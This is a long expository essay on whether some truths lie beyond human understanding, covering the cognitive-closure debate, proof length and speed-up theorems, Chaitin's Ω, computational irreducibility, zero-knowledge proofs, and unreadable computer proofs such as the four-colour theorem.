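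A more ambitious defence is that if some mind understands chess as AlphaZero plays it, a universal brain could run that mind's program and understand chess too. But another commenter points out that people cannot wipe their brains and load a new program. A third accepts that his future self might understand anything if new hardware gradually became part of his mind, but doubts that this future self could explain it all to him as he is now. The argument may therefore show that people could become beings who understand everything, which is not quite what Deutsch set out to prove.

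McGinn thinks someone born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, even though her brain is presumably as universal as anyone's. Dennett objects that McGinn assumes this without arguing for it. Even if McGinn is right, she lacks an experience but can still learn all the physics of red light. The example is therefore weak evidence that there is any scientific explanation she cannot understand.

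Deutsch's argument about what people could understand in principle also depends on unlimited time, so it leaves open how much they will understand in practice. A reader who could get through the Riemann proof in just over six months would need about 400 eighty-year lifetimes to read a trillion-line proof at the same pace. A shorter proof may not exist, since logicians can show that some theorems have no short proof in a given formal system.

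### Davidson on alien concepts

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, questioned whether it makes sense to talk about a system of concepts wholly unlike one's own. He linked having a system of concepts to having a language, so two groups could have different systems only if their languages could not be translated into each other. He then asked what it would mean for translation to fail completely.

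If nobody can translate any of a creature's noises, something else has to show that the noises are a language and express thoughts. The usual suggestion is that the alien system fits the evidence. Davidson argued that fitting all the possible evidence is the same as being true, so the alien system would have to be largely true but impossible to translate. He denied that anyone understands truth in another language apart from translation. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German sentence, and nobody could supply a second half for an untranslatable sentence.

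Davidson also considered whether people could know of a language they could reach only through an intermediary. In his example, people could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asked how people would know that the Saturnians were translating. The same question would arise if people relied on one AI system to tell them that another had understood something.

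Davidson thought that when translation fails only in part, people could make sense of the failure by relying on what they agree about. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend calls it a yawl. He may have misjudged the boat or he may use the word differently, and listeners can guess which only because they assume he is right about most other things. No general rule settles whether a disagreement is about beliefs or about concepts.

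Davidson's argument seems strong against an entirely alien system of thought, but cognitive closure does not require one. McGinn was talking about a single property in a world that people otherwise understand fairly well. Similarly, anyone who can check a machine's prediction about a protein already understands the prediction, but may be unable to translate the reasoning that led to it. Davidson accepts that local failures of translation like this are intelligible.

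He also says in passing that he will ignore cases in which translation works in only one direction, but those cases matter most here. An adult can describe what a five-year-old believes, but the five-year-old cannot describe relativity theory. McGinn suggests that people may be in the child's position when they try to explain consciousness. If the members of a species never developed beyond the level of a five-year-old, one of them might correctly point out that they could never judge that other creatures had radically different concepts. Relativity theory would still be true, and Nagel's view allows for truths that a species can never understand.

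### Dennett on understanding the question

Dennett accepted that some phenomena might in principle stay beyond human understanding forever. But he thought McGinn's monkey was a poor example, because a monkey can understand neither questions about electrons nor their answers, so it isn't baffled. People do understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. Dennett challenged McGinn to find a creature that definitely understands some question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

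McGinn had already described an imaginary creature that could understand a problem but never its solution. Its ideas can only copy what it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds work. It could notice that the pressure of a gas depends on its temperature and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer because it could not form the idea of a molecule. McGinn's real example was children, who often understand a problem before they can understand its solution. Children usually grow out of this, so they are not the permanent case Dennett wanted. However, Dennett's challenge would be hard to meet even if McGinn were right, because no other species is known to ask scientific questions.

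Dennett also argued from the linguistics of his opponents, Chomsky and Fodor. They emphasise that people can handle infinitely many sentences of their language, so Dennett asked why people could not understand the sentences that state the solution. But parsing a sentence is not enough to understand it. Most English speakers can parse "an electron has spin one-half" without knowing what spin is. A sentence can also be too long to hold in mind.

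Dennett's reply is most convincing in a described domain, where the question came from people. It does not apply to questions that people cannot form. If people were closed to some truth as monkeys are to electrons, they would not feel baffled either. So if machines begin to choose their own questions, Dennett's reply gives no assurance that people will be able to follow them.

### Tools, notation and other people

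Dennett conceded that McGinn's view of the brain's limits would be uncontroversially true if people had to do all their thinking in their heads. He thought an unaided brain could not grasp even long division, let alone calculus. People get further because they have built tools that do much of the work, and he considered language the greatest of these. Fodor, by contrast, held that every concept people can ever express is innate. Dennett mocked this view for implying that Aristotle had the concept of an airplane but never used it.

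Notation can help people understand as well as calculate faster. Multiplying XLVII by XXIX is awkward in Roman numerals, but a child can work out 47 × 29 column by column. She can also see that the answer is thirty 47s less one 47, or 1,363, which tells her why it is right and gives her a method for other multiplications. This doesn't prove that notation could make every concept available, but it does show that people can understand more than their unaided brains would allow.

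Other tools get a job done without giving their users any new understanding. Chomsky notes that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees by using sophisticated instruments. Similarly, a driver can follow a satellite navigator without learning anything about how to find her way. A comment on Deutsch's argument helps distinguish these tools from ones that add understanding. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone, and the commenter replies that the pencil helped because the important points ended up back in Einstein's head, where he could reason with them further.

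People also extend their minds by relying on each other. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still think and talk about elms, because botanists know which trees the word refers to. If borrowing a concept this way counts as having it, an individual's built-in limits matter much less, because she can have a concept of anything that an expert or an instrument can identify. But this is a weak sense of having a concept. A chess player could refer to "whatever AlphaZero detected in that position" without knowing what it was. There may also be nobody who can explain a machine's concept to her the way a botanist could explain how elms differ from beeches.

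### Where the dispute is about the word "understand"

Some of the disagreement about permanent limits is only about what to call "understanding". Chomsky's main historical example is gravity. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries wanted to explain the world as a machine whose parts push on each other. Isaac Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Chomsky says scientists responded by giving up on making the world itself intelligible and settling for intelligible theories about it. He therefore thinks Locke was right about the limits of human understanding of matter, whereas McGinn thinks Locke was probably wrong.

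Chomsky and McGinn can reach these opposite verdicts without disagreeing about any fact of physics. Physicists can state the law of gravity, explain the tides with it and calculate the path of a spacecraft. People understand gravity to a considerable degree if understanding requires only these abilities, but perhaps nobody understands it if understanding also requires seeing how one body could pull on another across empty space.

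*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), by Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry, argues that people may be able to represent a theory accurately even if they can't grasp it intuitively. *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure* replies that understanding a theory requires an inner grasp of it, not just a representation. Quantum physics is a good test of these two views. Dennett recalls that Richard Feynman, who probably understood it as well as anyone, said that nobody did. But if understanding a theory means being able to use it, physicists understand quantum physics fairly well, even though it is strange.

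Fodor doubted that McGinn's inaccessible explanation amounts to much. He thought the only substantive notion of an explanation is an explanation for people, so he could not see how having no explanation differs from having one that only God can understand. Machines could make the difference visible if one system predicted events that nobody else could predict, and taught a second system to predict them and to solve new problems with the same idea. People would then have good reason to think that the machines had an explanation that people lacked.

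Whether people could learn that idea is a question of fact. Chomsky thinks experiments could help find the boundary between problems and mysteries. A person who learned to explain the idea and use it in new cases would show that human minds are not closed to it. A failed attempt to teach it would show much less, because a better teacher or notation might succeed. People can be confident about rats because they know what a prime number is and can see that rats don't, but they have no similar way to see which concepts they themselves lack.

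## What logic and the theory of computation show

Arguments about cognitive closure depend on what human brains are like, and nobody knows enough about them to settle the arguments. Logicians and computer scientists have studied proofs and programs instead. Their results apply to anything that reasons in a finite number of steps, so the theorems limit machines as well as people.

### Proofs that shrink in a stronger system

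Logicians rank systems of arithmetic by what their statements can be about. First-order arithmetic has statements about all numbers, second-order arithmetic adds statements about all sets of numbers, and third-order arithmetic adds statements about all sets of those sets. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that moving up one level makes some proofs much shorter. There is an infinite list of statements that can be proved at both levels. Some fixed number of steps is enough to prove any of them at the higher level, but there is no limit on how many steps the proofs may need at the lower level.

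Gödel never published a proof of this speed-up theorem. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reports that other logicians, starting in 1952, proved versions that measure a proof's length by its number of symbols. Gödel's own claim measures length by the number of steps, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gives the first publicly known proof of it.

A simple example shows how a stronger system can shorten proofs. For any number n, one can state that first-order arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. In first-order arithmetic, the length of the shortest proof of this statement grows almost in proportion to n. In second-order arithmetic, a single proof shows that first-order arithmetic never leads to a contradiction, and the statement for any particular n follows at once.

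### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos gave a more vivid example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It uses a function f that takes two positive whole numbers and follows three rules:

- f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).

When the first number is 1, the function doubles the second. When the first number is 2, the values for second numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 4, 8 and 16. When the first number is 3, they are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The value of f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, meaning 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on. A stack of only five twos has nearly 20,000 digits.

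Boolos added the premises that the number 1 has a property D and that whenever a number has D, the next number does too. He then asked for a proof that f(5, 5) has D.

The number f(5, 5) obviously has D, because D passes from each number to the next forever. But first-order logic cannot express "and so on forever", so the straightforward first-order proof shows that 2 has D, then that 3 has it, and continues up to f(5, 5). As *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) explains, Boolos proved that any first-order proof in a standard system contains at least f(4, 4) symbols, and he concluded that no conceivable creature or device could ever write one out.

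Second-order logic allows a short proof, because it can define a new concept by talking about every set:

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains a number, also contains the next one.
2. Let N be the collection of everything that belongs to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. For any y in N, f(1, y) is also in N, because the values start at 2 and go up by 2 each time.
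4. Suppose f(n, y) is in N for every y in N. Then the same is true of f(n + 1, y). Its first value is 2, and each later value comes from applying f(n, ...) to the value before, which was already in N.
5. So f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are. In particular, f(5, 5) is in N.
6. The numbers with property D form an inductive set, by the last two premises. Everything in N therefore has D, including f(5, 5).

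Ketland (2005) reports in *Some more curious inferences* that the full second-order proof takes up less than a page. He also gives an everyday example of the same effect. If 100 people each live in one of the 99 houses on a street, at least two of them share a house. Anyone can see this by comparing the two numbers, but a first-order proof that avoids numbers and sets has to mention each person and house separately, and would probably need more than 100 million symbols.

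Boolos thought his example showed that standard first-order systems poorly describe how people reason, since people easily see that the conclusion follows. The example also shows that the length of a proof depends on the concepts its writer can use. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are therefore only weak evidence that people can never understand why the hypothesis is true, although the speed-up theorem does not guarantee that this proof has a short version.

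Finding a concept is also a different task from using it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to several automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed rules. The provers could not solve it without help. The researchers then added two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of what it means for f(x, y) to belong to every such set. With these, the provers found the intermediate steps themselves. A single definition combining the two was also enough, and with it one prover found a proof in a few milliseconds.

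*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) reports that people still generally have to supply the definition. We can infer little from this about language models, which can learn what an inductive set is from textbooks. But it is a clear case of a program that can carry out every step of a proof but lacks the idea that makes the proof short.

### Theorems with no short proof

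Even in stronger systems, some theorems have only long proofs. *Long and short proofs* (Calude and Staiger, 2022) shows that any consistent system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic has theorems whose shortest proofs are enormously longer than the theorems themselves. If a computer could calculate, from the length of a theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could find out whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that limit. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for every statement, so no program can calculate such a limit. The result covers standard set theory, in which mathematicians can express nearly all their work, and any stronger system they might adopt.

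Neither a machine nor a person could write out a proof too long to fit in the universe, so such proofs do not show a difference between them. Proofs that are short enough for a machine to write but too long for a person to read might. Within a given formal system, some theorems have no shorter proof. For example, a logician could choose n so that the shortest first-order proof that no n-symbol proof in arithmetic leads to a contradiction would fit in a data centre but take thousands of years to read. Yet anyone who accepts that arithmetic is consistent already understands why that statement is true.

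A theorem would stay beyond human understanding only if it had no short proof from any principles that people could come to find convincing. Lacking a short proof in today's systems is not enough, because people might later accept principles that allow one. Adding the theorem itself as an axiom would give a one-line proof, but that proof would explain nothing. None of these results identifies a theorem that a machine could prove but people could never prove in a way they understand.

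### Facts with no shorter description

Some things have no shorter description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. The first million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string of bits in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

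In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin treats a scientific theory as a program that computes the observations. A theory as long as the data explains nothing, because anyone could make one by copying the data into it. Chaitin traces this idea to Leibniz and sums it up as "comprehension is compression", which is close to Daniel Wilkenfeld's theory of understanding. If an object has no description shorter than itself, as with a record of coin tosses, there is therefore nothing to understand beyond the object itself.

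Chaitin found facts like this within mathematics. His number Ω (omega) is the probability that a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs stop. But someone who knew the first N binary digits of Ω could tell this for every program up to N bits long. They would run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that stopped. Once the first N digits of the total matched those of Ω, any program up to N bits long that was still running would never stop, because stopping would push the total above Ω.

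The digits of Ω contain so much information that they follow no pattern. Chaitin showed that nobody can calculate N digits of Ω with a program much shorter than N bits, or prove what they are from axioms that contain much less than N bits of information. He describes the value of each digit, 0 or 1, as a fact that is true for no reason. In *Meta Math!* he concludes that we cannot understand these facts because they cannot be compressed.

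The digits of Ω are probably the clearest examples of truths that will always be beyond human understanding, but machines can't understand them either. A machine with a finite program can work out only a finite number of the digits, and it would have no explanation for them.

Researchers also cannot easily use Kolmogorov complexity to show that a machine's result has nothing in it to understand. Chaitin proved that, beyond some size, nobody can use a given system of axioms to prove that any particular string has no shorter description. If such proofs existed for very complex strings, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some string has no description as short as the program itself, and then print that string. The program would then be a description that the proof had ruled out. People who find no pattern in a large AI output may therefore have missed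 one.

### Simple rules without shortcuts

A short description does not guarantee understanding either, because Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long the program takes to run. One example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram recalls that in 1981 he ran every rule of a certain simple kind on a computer. He expected simple rules to produce simple behaviour, but one of them, rule 30, produced complex behaviour.

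In rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001. After many steps, the pattern has some regular stripes on the left, but much of it looks random.

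Anyone can find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row by working out all the rows before it. Wolfram claims that many systems can't be predicted much more quickly than this, a property he calls computational irreducibility. To predict such a system, a person or an AI has to do roughly as much computation as the system does. Wolfram bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which neither people nor AIs can do more sophisticated computations than the systems they study. The principle is a broad hypothesis rather than a theorem, and it is usually very hard to prove that a particular system has no shortcut.

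Wolfram tested the idea on a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers, trained on 32 million examples of how one cellular automaton develops. He gave it the first half of new patterns and had it predict the second half. It mostly got the simple regions right and the complicated ones wrong. Results from a network this small are weak evidence about what current systems can do, and the experiment could not show whether the network had missed a shortcut.

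Wolfram answers "inevitably and firmly no" to the question of whether AI will eventually solve all of science. He also thinks that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are features that can be predicted with limited effort. Science has mostly studied these pockets, and he expects AI to help find more of them. His conclusion therefore allows AI to make any number of discoveries, but rules out a machine that can always skip to the answer. A machine that reported the colour of the cell in the millionth row of an irreducible system would have calculated it faster than people can, without any deeper insight into why the cell had that colour.

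### Being convinced without learning why

People can also be convinced that something is true without learning anything about why. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which make this idea exact. Suppose Alice has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Many maps have no such colouring, and Bob doubts that this one does. Alice can convince him without revealing her colouring:

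1. She randomly swaps the three colours around, for example turning all the red regions blue, the blue ones green and the green ones red. She then covers every region.
2. Bob picks any border on the map.
3. Alice uncovers the two regions on either side, and Bob checks that their colours differ.
4. They start again, with a new random swap.

If the map had no valid colouring, at least one border would have the same colour on both sides, whatever Alice put under the covers. On a map with 100 borders, Bob would have at least a 1% chance of catching her in each round. Her chance of going uncaught for 2,000 rounds would be less than one in 500 million.

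Bob learns nothing about the colouring, because in each round he sees only two different colours chosen at random. He could have produced the same record by picking such pairs himself. The random swaps also stop him from combining rounds to work out the colouring.

The method works for mathematics in general. A computer can turn the question of whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines into a map that has a valid three-colouring exactly when such a proof exists. Cryptographic codes can replace the covers. Someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could therefore convince every mathematician that the hypothesis is true without showing them any of the proof.

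Bob has an excellent reason to believe Alice and understands why her method would expose a fraud, but he has no idea how to colour the map. A person can therefore be convinced that a claim is true without understanding at all why it is true. However, Bob's ignorance doesn't show that the colouring is hard to understand, since Alice could show it to him at any time. A formal proof written by an AI system is different because nobody is hiding it. People can search it for an explanation, but whether they will find one is an open question.

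### When a discovery loop keeps discovering

Even when a proof exists, a machine may take too long to find it. Calude and Staiger point out that a program that tries every string of symbols in turn will eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one, but is too slow to be practical. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how much faster a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. If the time needed grew only in proportion to n or n squared, he thought a machine could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. AI systems could be very good at deciding the statements people ask about without having a method that fast for every statement.

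Today's systems learn where to look. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a loop that many of them use. The system generates a batch of candidates, such as proofs or molecules, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The system stores the accepted candidates and retrains on them, which changes what it is likely to generate next. If the number of valid results is finite and the store contains no errors at the start, the system will eventually find all of them with probability one, provided that four conditions hold:

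1. The system never loses a valid result that it has stored.
2. It keeps giving every undiscovered result a chance. The chance can shrink from round to round, but slowly enough that the chances add up to infinity.
3. Whenever it generates an undiscovered valid result, the verifier has at least some fixed probability of accepting it.
4. The verifier never accepts an invalid result.

Retraining can break the second condition if it keeps making the system's early successes more likely, because everything else then becomes less likely. Suppose a result has a 1% chance of turning up in the first round, and the chance halves each round after that. The chances add up to 2%, so the system will probably never find it, however long it runs. Avestimehr and colleagues show that pulling the system back towards a fixed starting distribution at every retraining prevents this, because no result's chance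 can then fall below a fixed fraction of its chance under that distribution.

If retraining never widens the range of results a system can generate, the retraining loop will never find anything outside the original range. This does not prove that a language model can only rearrange its training data, because such a model gives almost any string of symbols some tiny probability, and so almost nothing is strictly outside its range. In practice, what matters is which results have a reasonable chance of appearing within the available computing budget, and the theorem does not settle how far those go beyond the training data. The theorem's formal model also allows people to widen the range by suggesting new directions.

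Mistakes by the verifier matter more as discoveries become rarer. Suppose a verifier accepts every valid result and 1% of invalid ones. If a batch contains 1,000 new valid results and 9,000 invalid ones, the system stores 1,000 discoveries and about 90 errors. Later, when most valid candidates are repeats, a batch might contain only 10 new valid results and the same 9,000 invalid ones. About 90% of the newly stored results are then errors, and retraining on them can make the system generate more errors. Lean largely avoids this problem, but laboratory tests and human judgement do not.

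Even with a perfect verifier, discovery may slow down. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that a few valid results are easy to generate and the many others are increasingly unlikely. If the chance of the jth most likely result is proportional to 1/j^α, with α greater than 1, then finding D different results takes a number of candidates proportional to D^α, as long as valid candidates remain a steady share of the output. For example, if α is 2, making ten times as many discoveries requires about a hundred times as many candidates. The value of α has to be measured in each field, and some fields may not follow this pattern at all.

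In these theorems, a discovery is an item that the system has not yet stored, whether or not anyone can explain it. The theorems also assume a set of valid results for the system to find, which suits a domain that has already been described. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out conceptual reframing and new kinds of measurement. A guarantee of eventually finding everything is also weaker than it sounds, since trying every string would eventually find every proof of a limited length.

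### Whether anyone would want these truths

Logicians built most of these examples to make a point about proofs. No one needed to know whether f(5, 5) has property D. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin says he doesn't know why anyone would want to prove what the digits of Ω are. A very long proof also doesn't show that a theorem is important. Calude and Staiger describe infinite sets of "trivially true" statements that a simple program can recognise, but whose proofs in a given system are as long as those of its hardest theorems.

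The theorems establish that some truths have no short proof in a given system and that others have no explanation. They do not show that AI systems will find such truths, or that any of these truths will answer a question people care about. Mathematicians tend to choose problems that connect with ideas they already have, so their theorems may be more likely than arbitrary ones to have short explanations. No theorem guarantees this, so the best evidence is what has happened to the long proofs that computers have produced.

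## Computer proofs before 2026 that no one could read

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed their proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976 with 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could read the computer's part. People have had longer to understand this proof than any other computer proof, so the fifty years since are a fair test of whether time makes such results easier to understand.

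### How the four-colour proof works

The four colour theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852 after colouring a map of England's counties. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later.

Every correct proof so far follows Kempe's plan. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries, and any map with fewer countries than that one would need at most four colours. Kempe tried to show that every map contains some arrangement of countries that this smallest map could not contain, which would mean that no map needs five colours.

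If a country has three neighbours, we can remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put it back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is free. If it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it, Kempe freed a colour by following the chain of connected red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green, which frees red. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so a similar swap of blue and yellow, starting at the blue neighbour, frees blue.

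Every map that matters for the proof has a country with at most five neighbours, so Kempe had only one case left, a country with exactly five. He made two colour swaps at once, and Heawood showed that the swaps can interfere with each other. Later mathematicians replaced the five-neighbour country with a list of larger arrangements of countries, called configurations. A list is "unavoidable" if every map that matters for the proof contains at least one configuration from it. A configuration is "reducible" if the smallest map needing five colours could not contain it. An unavoidable list of reducible configurations therefore proves that no map needs five colours.

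To show that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians use a kind of bookkeeping that Heinrich Heesch invented. They can assume that every country has at least five neighbours, because Kempe dealt with countries with fewer.

1. Give each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. The charges on the whole map always add up to 12.
2. Move charge around by a fixed rule. For example, each country with five neighbours gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that itself has seven or more.
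3. The total is still 12, so some country ends up with a positive charge.
4. If that country has five neighbours, it kept some charge because one of them has only five or six.
5. If it has seven neighbours, it started at −1 and received charge from at least six of them. Two of those six must be next to each other, and both have five neighbours.
6. Countries with six neighbours stay at zero, and those with eight or more cannot receive enough to become positive.

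So every such map has a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six. These two configurations form an unavoidable list, but neither is reducible. Appel and Haken used 487 rules instead of one and worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand to build a better list.

The computer then tested whether each configuration was reducible. It checked whether every colouring of the ring of countries around the configuration either extended to the inside or would do so after some colours were swapped. The largest rings had 14 countries and 199,291 essentially different colourings. Duede and Davey describe the computer's task as finding a four-colouring of each map on the list, which would have been much easier.

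Accounts also disagree about how long the list was. The published proof used 1,482 configurations, the number Appel and Haken give in their own account. The mathematician Robin Wilson explains that their preprint of July 1976 had 1,936, but some appeared twice and others contained smaller ones already on the list. Duede and Davey give 1,834, another early count. Appel and Haken later reduced the list to 1,405.

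A person could in principle do the computer's part. Wilson reports an estimate that checking the computer's output for one of the harder configurations would take about five years of full-time work. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a lower estimate of 3,000 hours for a configuration with a ring of 14. Even at the lower rate, checking the 137 configurations of that size in a simpler proof from 1997 would take one person about 200 working years. A large team could share the work, but its members would learn little except that each case passes the check.

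### What fifty years have added

People first tried to decide whether to believe the proof. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. The journal's referees checked the handwritten part using complete notes and the computer's part by running a separate program.

Some specialists still had doubts in 1993, when four of them tried to read the proof and soon gave up. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues say that the handwritten part worried them more than the computer's, because as far as they knew nobody had independently checked all of it. They spent a year making a simpler proof along the same lines, with 633 configurations and 32 rules, but it still needed a computer. Thomas, one of the four, wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

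The remaining doubts about correctness should have ended in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Gonthier recalls in *Formal Proof* that he began by verifying only part of the 1997 program. He then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the program was meant to do, and he could settle that only by formalising the whole theorem. Spelling out every step also led him to some new mathematics, including a version, for maps, of the theorem that a closed curve has an inside and an outside.

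Some proofs have used longer lists to meet other goals. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, used only the simplest kind of reducible configuration and needed 2,822 of them. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, needed more than 8,200 but proved a stronger result. Where earlier proofs found one place in a map where the colouring problem could shrink, theirs finds many separate places, and the number grows in proportion to the size of the map.

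This makes colouring much faster. With Appel and Haken's method, the number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of countries. Wilson calculates that, at a million steps a second, colouring a map of 1,000 countries would take more than eleven days. The 1997 method would take one second and the 2026 method about a hundredth of a second, ignoring constant factors. People have therefore learned a good deal about how to colour maps. The 2026 team is now extending its ideas to surfaces such as the doughnut.

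Mathematicians still have no short explanation of why four colours are enough for any map. Feghali's *A shorter proof of the Four Colour Theorem* (2024) announced a proof that people could check with pen and paper. Specialists do not seem to have accepted it, since Inoue and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that all correct proofs use computers. One of those colleagues, Carsten Thomassen, told Quanta Magazine (*The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026) that he would never stop thinking about a proof that doesn't use a computer.

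A short proof of the four colour theorem will probably need a different method from Appel and Haken's. Edward Moore constructed a map in which every reducible configuration known at the time had a ring of at least 12 countries, and a ring of 12 has 22,144 colourings. Wilson concludes that a proof along Appel and Haken's lines will almost certainly always need a computer. It remains open whether some other idea would give a short proof, and Appel and Haken thought that people might never know.

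### Whether a proof has to be readable

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem has changed the meaning of "proof". Proofs had been convincing, possible to formalise, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read one through and check it. His example of a surveyable proof was Gauss's pairing of the numbers from 1 to 100. The four-colour proof was convincing, but people could fill a gap in it only by running a computer, which Tymoczko considered an experiment.

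Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius among them called Simon. Simon proves many results that the others can check. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was the same kind of step, although people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs had always relied on such evidence. Anyone who uses a calculation assumes that the method is sound, that whoever did the calculation followed it correctly, and that the reported answer is the one they got. Gauss's proof that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, for example, ends by multiplying 50 by 101. On this view, Appel and Haken's proof differed from earlier ones only in the amount of calculation.

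That is a good reply to the claim that the theorem is a new kind of knowledge, which Duede and Davey also reject, but it does not help anyone understand the theorem. Someone who gets 50 × 101 wrong can still see why the pairing works, because the explanation comes before the calculation. The four-colour proof gives no reason why every configuration on the list is reducible, except that the computer checked them all. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that this made the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

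William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought people objected to the computer proof mainly because they wanted to understand it as well as know the result, not because they doubted the theorem. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't want a list of answers.

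Thurston underestimated how much people doubted the proof of the four-colour theorem, as Robertson and colleagues' attempt to read it shows. But he was right that people would still want an explanation. Mathematicians such as Thomassen are still looking for one, even though Gonthier's formal proof gave people better grounds for believing this theorem than they have for most others.

### The Kepler conjecture

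In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data, because they had to rule out thousands of arrangements by calculation.

*Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales had meanwhile started a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that the formal proof has about half a million lines of code, which expand into hundreds of millions of elementary steps.

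The formal proof answered the referees' question but did not make the argument easier to follow. As with the four-colour theorem, mathematicians understand the strategy but not why all the cases turn out as they do, and there are too many cases to go through.

A related problem does have a short proof. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved, in about twenty pages, which packing of balls is densest in eight dimensions. She constructed a function that sets an upper limit on the density of any packing, and a packing people already knew reaches that limit exactly. Other mathematicians have shown that this method can't give Kepler's figure in three dimensions. If a short explanation exists there, it would need a different idea.

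### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In an endless list whose entries are all +1 or −1, a step size of 3 picks out the entries in positions 3, 6, 9 and so on. Paul Erdős conjectured that, for every such list and any limit, some step size gives a running total that passes the limit in the positive or negative direction.

If the limit is 1, anyone can check this by hand. For each step size, the first two entries must be opposite, then the third and fourth, and so on, or the sum would reach 2 or −2. Let entry 1 be +1. Then:

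- Entry 2 is −1 and entry 4 is +1, so entry 3 is −1.
- Entry 6 is the opposite of entry 3, so it is +1, and entry 12 is the opposite of entry 6, so it is −1.
- Entry 5 is the opposite of entry 6, so it is −1. Entry 10 is then +1, and entry 9 is −1.

With a step size of 3, entries 9 and 12 are the third and fourth, so they must have opposite signs, but both are −1. Starting with −1 reverses every sign and leads to the same contradiction, so no list of 12 entries stays within the limit.

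If the limit is 2, the same kind of reasoning is much longer. In February 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a program that tests whether a large set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. It found a list of 1,160 entries that stays within the limit, and a proof that no list of 1,161 does. The proof took up about 13 gigabytes.

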